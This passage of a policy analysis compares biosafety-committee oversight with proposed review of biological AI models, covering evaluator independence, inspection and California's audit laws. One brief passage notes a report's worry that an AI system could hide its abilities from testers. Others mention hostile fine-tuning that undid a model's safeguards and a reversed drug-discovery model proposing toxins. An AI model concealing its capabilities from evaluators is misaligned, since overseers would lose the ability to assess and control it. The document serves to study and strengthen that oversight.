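Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the classification rules. Before collecting data, an investigator would classify it, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee trained in the rules would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or some of its members would conduct the review for a small set of more worrying experiments. Investigators and committees could appeal adverse decisions to an independent body.

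This arrangement resembles the NIH Guidelines, under which the investigator proposes a category, a local committee reviews it and NIH takes a few difficult cases. Bloomfield and colleagues would change the parts they think failed. Because NIH both funds research and oversees it, they want a neutral arbiter that neither funds scientists nor is hostile to them. They credit self-regulation with protecting academic autonomy, but argue that it can give too much authority to people who aren't objective about the risks. They call "end-to-end self-regulation", in which the institution handles every stage, likely inappropriate for AI trained on pathogen data, though their own plan keeps local committees for first review.

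Bloomfield and colleagues would also limit those committees' discretion. Federal policies have asked scientists to judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", a phrase they consider too vague for consistent decisions, much as GAO did. Yet they define each of their own levels above 0 by what data are "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system. They expect the Board to replace this phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities, so consistency depends on work that nobody has done yet.

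The appeals and deadlines draw on NIH's experience with a different kind of committee, the data-access committees that review requests for human genetic data. Applying can take months, and some applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions that they had little way to challenge. Comments to ABSA International showed similar frustration with delays in IBC reviews, but the NIH Guidelines set no deadline for an IBC's decision. A guaranteed deadline would help researchers only if the committees had enough staff to meet it. Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund the secure computing platform, with fees supporting its running costs, but don't propose a budget for the committees.

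Finally, the rules would bind private companies as well as grant holders. Bloomfield and colleagues think NIH could write a first version if Congress is slow to act, as NIH did for recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but they regard an NIH-only system as undesirable. The 1976 Guidelines give some reason for caution about the interim option, since Congress never passed the law that was meant to give them a firmer legal basis.

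The proposal's largest limitation is that it covers only newly created data. The fine-tuning study used viral genomes that were presumably already public, so the Board could not have prevented it. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models' dangerous abilities depend more on detailed measurements of what viral mutations do than on the sequences already available. Laboratories have yet to make most of these measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models learn enough from them.

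### Proposals that put the review elsewhere

Other proposals differ mainly in who would examine a model. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed that developers of frontier models test them for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, reduce those risks and publish their findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the developers would be accountable to a government agency. This is delegated oversight in which the developer reviews its own work first, as an institution with an IBC does, and the published findings would serve some of the same purpose as a biosafety committee's minutes. Anthropic would be subject to these rules and has a commercial interest in their design. A framework for frontier developers could easily miss a university group that builds a small, specialised model of viral proteins, which may pose a greater biological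 risk.

Private evaluators could take over that first review. A California bill introduced in 2025, Senate Bill 813, proposed that the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, which would give the developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The bill covered AI in general. Its nearest parallel in biosafety is the commercial IBC, except that developers would be buying legal protection as well as a review. The accreditation of IRBs gives some reason for caution, since federal officials told GAO they knew of no evidence that it improved a board's work.

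In *Nature*, Norman and Bailey propose updating policies on dual-use research to reflect the risks of new technologies, including AI, while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Such policies have relied on institutions to identify risky projects among their own, so updated versions would probably still leave the first judgement to the institution. The July policy has since replaced the American policies, so its forthcoming guidance is the obvious place to try the idea in the United States.

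Chan and colleagues argue instead for tying duties to what a model can do, through capability thresholds and proportionate responsibilities for everyone involved in biological AI. Unlike rules that classify data, these thresholds would still cover a model that learned a dangerous skill from harmless-looking data. But they require measuring the skill, and Chan and colleagues stress how much results vary with the task and the user. In one 2026 study, novices with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Both studies tested general-purpose language models, and a model that designs proteins would need different tests. A reviewer could rate the same system as high or low risk depending on which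 test the rules prescribed.

The bills that the Congressional Research Service describes would not determine who reviews models. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for making biological datasets usable by AI, S. 3952 would have it develop standards and evaluation tools, and S. 4363 concerns the next national assessment of biological threats. Any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. A group of researchers, AI companies and biotechnology firms has asked Congress for a narrower law requiring screening of orders for synthetic DNA and of the equipment that makes it. Such a law would extend screening to customers without federal funding, but it would not require review of the models.

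## Which of the committees' failures would recur in review of AI models

Some of the biosafety committees' failures would probably recur in review of biological AI models, because their causes, such as reviewers depending on the people they review, are not specific to laboratories. The differences between a model and an experiment would affect how much harm these failures do and how easily anyone could catch them. No federal rule yet requires review of these models, so anyone drafting a rule can still try to avoid the committees' failures.

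### How a model differs from a laboratory experiment

A laboratory hazard normally stays in one building, and a committee that approved the wrong precautions can suspend the work or review it again, as Virginia Tech's did. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can similarly withdraw it. But once people have downloaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer can't get them back, and anyone with the skill can train a copy further. In the analysis that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% of 57 advanced biological tools had at least one open-source component. In November 2026 a panel advising California's governor recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Such an order could switch off a model on the developer's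 servers but not the copies on other people's computers.

A biosafety committee also has written containment standards to apply, but nobody has written equivalent standards for AI models. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the most dangerous capabilities. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose private audits of the companies with the most advanced general-purpose AI, but they too find no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for an audit.

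Existing tests are hard to turn into such criteria. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the best general-purpose model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Chan and colleagues caution that a high score doesn't establish that a model could help someone complete an experiment. The test also provides little information about a model that only designs proteins.

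The committee that reviews the neuroscientist's mouse experiment can judge her plan on paper, because biologists know how her vector behaves. A developer can't fully predict from a training plan what a model will be able to do, so a reviewer has to test the model, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out its abilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safeguards, to learn the worst case if the safeguards fail. Chan and colleagues add that a model can do more with software that lets it plan its work and use tools, so testing the model alone may understate the danger.

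A test result also goes out of date. The neuroscientist must return to her committee if she changes the gene in her vector. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI, a certificate that covers a specific model version and its safety settings and lapses when either changes significantly. They acknowledge that experts haven't agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. Someone with no connection to the developer may change a downloaded model, and nobody would then file an amendment. Researchers partly undid the exclusion of viral data from Evo 2 by modifying the released model. Others reversed the goal a drug-discovery model was optimising for, and within hours it proposed toxic molecules. A review before release would therefore have to cover what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning.

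Biological AI models are easier to oversee than laboratory research because there are fewer of them. Thousands of biosafety committees may each review dozens of projects a year, while the analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found only 1,107 biological tools worldwide. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of a frontier AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At that price, testing the 57 advanced tools once would cost $17 million to $34 million, and testing all 1,107 would cost roughly $330 million to $660 million. The true cost is probably lower, since a small protein model should be much cheaper to test than a large company's systems. A government could afford to have every advanced model tested, but not every laboratory protocol.

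This advantage may shrink. Developers released almost as many biological tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined, and fine-tuning lets many more people make new versions of existing models.

### Inactive reviewers and missing audits

Some biosafety committees stayed idle for years because NIH accepted registration as evidence of review and hardly ever checked. A developer could register an in-house AI committee that never meets, as Mount Sinai did with its biosafety committee. A private evaluator that charges for each test is more likely to do some testing, but that testing could be minimal.

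In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, worries that companies may test models for show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. In the same article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a law. The history of the committees supports both views. Tulane and Rockefeller began meeting in person after NIH clarified its rules, while the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center complied by keeping minutes that recorded little more than who attended.

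An inactive reviewer would do more damage with downloadable models than with laboratory work, because nobody can undo the release of a model it approved. Inspection is the obvious safeguard, but its value depends on how often it happens. The table gives the chance that an inactive reviewer escapes notice for ten years, assuming that the chance of inspection is the same every year, that the years are independent, and that an inspector always recognises inactivity.

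| Chance of inspection each year | Chance of escaping for ten years |
|---|---|
| 1% (slightly more than the Office for Human Research Protections manages for IRBs) | 90% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 13% (about the FDA's rate for organisations that run IRBs) | 25% |
| One in three | Under 2% |

These figures are only illustrative. Real inspectors follow up complaints and past violations, so they find notorious reviewers sooner than the figures suggest and less conspicuous ones later. Inspectors also miss problems. If they recognised an inactive reviewer only half the time, its chance of escaping detection with one inspection every three years would rise from under 2% to about 16%.

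Even frequent inspections of evaluators would come too late for many models. If inspectors visited a third of evaluators each year, an evaluator would wait three years on average for its first inspection, and one that reviewed ten models a year would have reviewed about thirty by then. Inspectors would do better to re-test a sample of models after an evaluator approves them and before the developer releases them. This is easier than checking a committee's judgement of an experiment, because an inspector can run the same tests on an identical copy of the model.

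Such inspection is feasible because there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI. They propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Many of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and might gain from a larger market for audits, though the new body would also oversee them. The accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors completing checklists and missing wider problems, so inspection is better at finding poor work than preventing it.

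In September 2026 California enacted AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and an amended version of SB 813, the bill to designate private organisations that check AI models. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a state agency may investigate alleged violations, strike auditors off the register and refer cases for enforcement. Auditors who want the higher status of "independent verification organization" must demonstrate expertise and then report each year on their methods, governance and funding. The article describes no routine inspection of auditors' work. Unless the agency adds inspections, the state will rely on auditors' own reports and on complaints, as NIH does with biosafety committees.

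### Inconsistent decisions and the search for a lenient evaluator

Reviewers of AI models would disagree more than biosafety committees do, since they have no agreed minimum standard. Their disagreements would also matter more, because a lax biosafety level mainly endangers people near one laboratory, while a downloadable model that one lenient evaluator passes is available everywhere, including where a stricter evaluator would have refused it.

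Suppose each evaluator wrongly passes a hazardous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer who can approach only one evaluator has a 10% chance of a wrong pass, but with five evaluators the chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Limiting the developer to one evaluator would help more than halving the error rate to 5%, which would still leave a 23% chance of a wrong pass in five attempts.

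Real evaluators' errors would not be fully independent. If they all used the same test, they would tend to miss the same hazards. A developer would then gain less by trying several evaluators, but if one evaluator approved a hazardous model, the rest probably would too. GAO's undercover test suggests that reviewers with different habits make different errors, since only one of the three boards approved the protocol.

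A register of refusals would limit this kind of shopping. Evaluators would have to check it before accepting a model, and a developer whose model had failed would have to show what had changed. The register should list every application from the day the developer submits it, because a developer could withdraw before a formal refusal, as GAO's investigators did when two boards asked too many questions.

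Government could instead choose the evaluator. California's panel recommended that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, which would give the developer only one attempt. Requiring two independent passes would cut the chance of wrongly approving an unsafe model to 1% in this example. But if evaluators also wrongly failed one safe model in ten, 19% of safe models would fail at least one review.

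A common test would address the source of the inconsistency. It would also spare reviewers a problem that Bloomfield and colleagues note among IRB members, who must regularly weigh the drawbacks and benefits of studies far outside their expertise. But developers could learn to pass a fixed test without making the model safer. Brundage and colleagues propose keeping test questions private and having companies promise not to train on them.

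UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under California's recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and licensed verifiers would turn them into testing procedures. Two verifiers could still write tests of different difficulty from the same standard. The state could check for this by sending both the same model. Nobody has run this experiment on biosafety committees, and it would be much easier with software.

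### Secrecy

Institutions withheld committee minutes partly to protect trade secrets, security and staff. AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy and more commercial value at stake. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually let outsiders examine non-public systems under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluator was. Test questions and answers about dangerous pathogens can also be hazardous to publish.

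How well outsiders can check a review depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone with the skill can test a model they can download, and outside researchers found a weakness in Evo 2's safeguard by doing so. Nobody can repeat a biosafety committee's review of a closed laboratory in this way. But these tests are possible only after release, and if a model stays on the developer's servers, outsiders know little beyond what the developer and its evaluator choose to publish.

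Published decisions are the main safeguard. A useful decision would describe what the evaluator tested, what access it had, what it concluded and how confident it was. The public version could omit hazardous details if a regulator received the full version, and the California recommendations would give regulators unredacted findings. NIH, by contrast, has no routine way to check what an institution has removed from its minutes.

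The public record should also name developers that refuse a test. The British government has an institute that tests advanced models before release, but according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), nothing requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses access. An outsider who sees no report can't tell whether the developer refused or the test is still under way, much as Hammond could not always tell whether a committee was idle or secretive. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

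### Conflicts of interest

An in-house AI committee would have the same conflict of interest as a university's biosafety committee, and a private evaluator would have the same conflict as a commercial committee. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework".

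Aircraft certification shows how in-house review can go wrong even when government appoints the reviewers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees certify the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Like Adelman at Virginia Tech, these employees had to tell people with power over their careers that something wasn't good enough.

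Outside evaluators have a different problem, because they need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. A biosafety officer can usually walk into a laboratory at their own institution. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers.

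*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined the effects of this dependence in twelve African AI evaluation projects and in three joint tests of AI systems involving ten government-backed institutes. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computers, funding or access it needed never achieved more than partial independence. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the published record does not show it running a model. The sample is small and none of it concerns biological design tools, but it supports giving evaluators a legal right of access, since even an evaluator that can publish whatever it likes has little freedom if the developer can block the next test.

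The conflict of interest would be harder to manage in AI because evaluators would have so few clients. Financial auditors typically treat a client that provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because few companies build the most advanced systems. The small number of developers would, however, make central inspection easier. An evaluator of biological models would have more potential clients, though many would be university groups with little money to pay for tests.

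Other safeguards limit evaluators' financial ties to developers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants agreed that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, sometimes for work that Andersen then had to audit. California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, and from assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past twelve months.

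Developers in California will still choose and pay their auditors. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the market for bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Brundage and colleagues list insurers and industry-wide levies as other possible funding sources but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. Even with a pool, someone other than the developers would have to assign the evaluators, or developers could still reward lenient ones with more work.

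### Who is covered, and who can do the work

If government attached review of AI models to research grants, the requirement would not bind developers without grants. The NIH Guidelines have the same gap, but the results would be worse for AI models. A company that ignores the NIH Guidelines mostly endangers its own staff and neighbours, while a company or foreign laboratory that releases an unreviewed model makes it available to everyone, including people in countries that require review.

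California's new laws don't depend on grants, but they also leave a gap. From 2029, anyone who sells an AI audit needed for compliance with state law must register, but the laws don't require developers to commission one. Their incentive is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues over harm from the model. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the November recommendations would make independent testing compulsory throughout a model's training, development and deployment, but they have no legal force until the legislature acts.

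A compulsory law could still miss biological models if it covered only frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI by performance on general benchmarks, which a genome model could fail while being unusually good at predicting how a virus evolves. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. For biology, a threshold based on training data or tested capability would make more sense than one based on computing power. The law should also apply to anyone who releases a model, whoever funded it. Complying would be hardest for small developers, and some might decide not to release a useful model. A national law would still leave out models made elsewhere, so Bloomfield and colleagues think other leading countries in biology must adopt similar rules.

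A shortage of expertise is the failure most likely to get worse. A biosafety committee can usually find a microbiologist on campus or at another institution, but few people understand the virology, machine learning and security needed to review biological models. Many AI specialists also hold shares in the companies they would review. Brundage and colleagues would let such people contribute to an audit if they disclose their holdings, but not lead it.

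However, a small team can test AI models from anywhere in the country, whereas somebody has to inspect each laboratory in person. Pooling experts in a few well-funded groups would therefore make more sense than asking every university to find its own, as NIH does for biosafety committees. Shared tools would also help, such as Inspect, the testing software that the British institute has released for anyone to use. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academic researchers as part-time auditors. Government would have to protect evaluators from some lawsuits, or they might refuse to assess the riskiest models, where an honest mistake could cost them far more than they earn. That protection should cover only evaluators who test properly.

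### The case for delegation and the case against it

The best argument for delegation is that a developer's staff, like local biosafety reviewers, learn things that outside reviewers learn late or never. They know which viral sequences are in the training data, and they can object before the model exists. Some participants in the *Open Problems* workshop thought developers should produce at least the first analysis of a model's risks, for outside evaluators to check, challenge or extend.

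Delegated reviewers can also handle more cases and decide them sooner. Advarra promises a biosafety review within ten days, while the new federal body for dangerous pathogen research will normally have 90. Developers may revise a model several times in 90 days. Private evaluators can hire as the work grows and pay salaries that government can't match. They can also specialise, as SecureBio does in biological risks.

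The strongest argument against delegating review now is that government has no standard for AI reviewers to apply, whereas NIH gave biosafety committees its containment rules. Without an agreed hazard test, AI reviewers would have to decide what counts as dangerous as well as whether a model meets that definition, and the developer would often choose the reviewers. The damage from wrongly approving a downloadable model would also be permanent and worldwide, so the system would protect the public only as well as its least rigorous reviewer does. Local knowledge would also matter less, since a model behaves the same way everywhere.

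Central review has weaknesses of its own. If a single body misjudged a type of model, no second reviewer would catch the error. Political leaders could pressure it to approve a national champion or obstruct a critic. Its staff might fall behind the technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes this last point about the British institute, and adds that compulsory testing won't be enough if a system can hide its abilities from testers. That worry applies mainly to advanced general-purpose systems and is much less plausible for a model that only predicts protein shapes.

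Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a mistake can be reversed. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it when an inspector finds a problem, so a quick local review with later inspection resembles the biosafety system at its best. The argument for central approval in advance is strongest for the few powerful biological models whose developers want to release the weights. Government could connect the two approaches by requiring local reviewers to refer any model that no standard test fits to a central authority, as biosafety committees must do with experiments the Guidelines don't cover.

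### What each design would need

| Safeguard | In-house committee | Accredited private evaluators | Central public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of refusals | Lists models that the committee rejected, so that the developer can't quietly release them later | Lists every application, so that evaluators can see earlier attempts | Shares refusals with other countries' reviewers |
| Published decisions | Give reasons, conditions and dissenting votes | Also disclose who paid and what access the evaluator had | Also name developers that refused access |
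| Inspection | Outside experts re-test a sample and look for models that never reached the committee | An oversight body re-tests a sample before release | An independent auditor, such as GAO, checks the body's work |
| Appeal | To a body outside the developer | To the oversight body, which sees the first evaluator's results | To an independent tribunal |
| Power to withdraw approval of the reviewer | Government takes over the developer's reviews | The oversight body suspends or revokes accreditation | Legislators can change the body's powers or leadership |

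Appeals need careful design because each one gives a hazardous model another chance to pass. If the appeal body simply repeated the test with the same 10% error rate, a hazardous model's chance of a wrong pass would rise from 10% to 19%. A body that examines why the first evaluator refused the model should do better. Appeals also tend to correct only wrongful refusals, since developers will challenge those but nobody involved has a reason to challenge a wrongful approval. To correct wrongful approvals, inspectors and outside researchers would need the right to ask for a second review before release.

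If an AI evaluator lost its accreditation for careless work, every model it had passed would need a new review, and some of those models would already be on thousands of computers. This problem rarely arises with laboratories. After GAO's test, Coast IRB could at least stop enrolment in the studies it had approved. The oversight body could reduce the damage by letting new AI evaluators review only models that stay on the developer's servers, until inspectors had re-tested enough of the evaluators' work.
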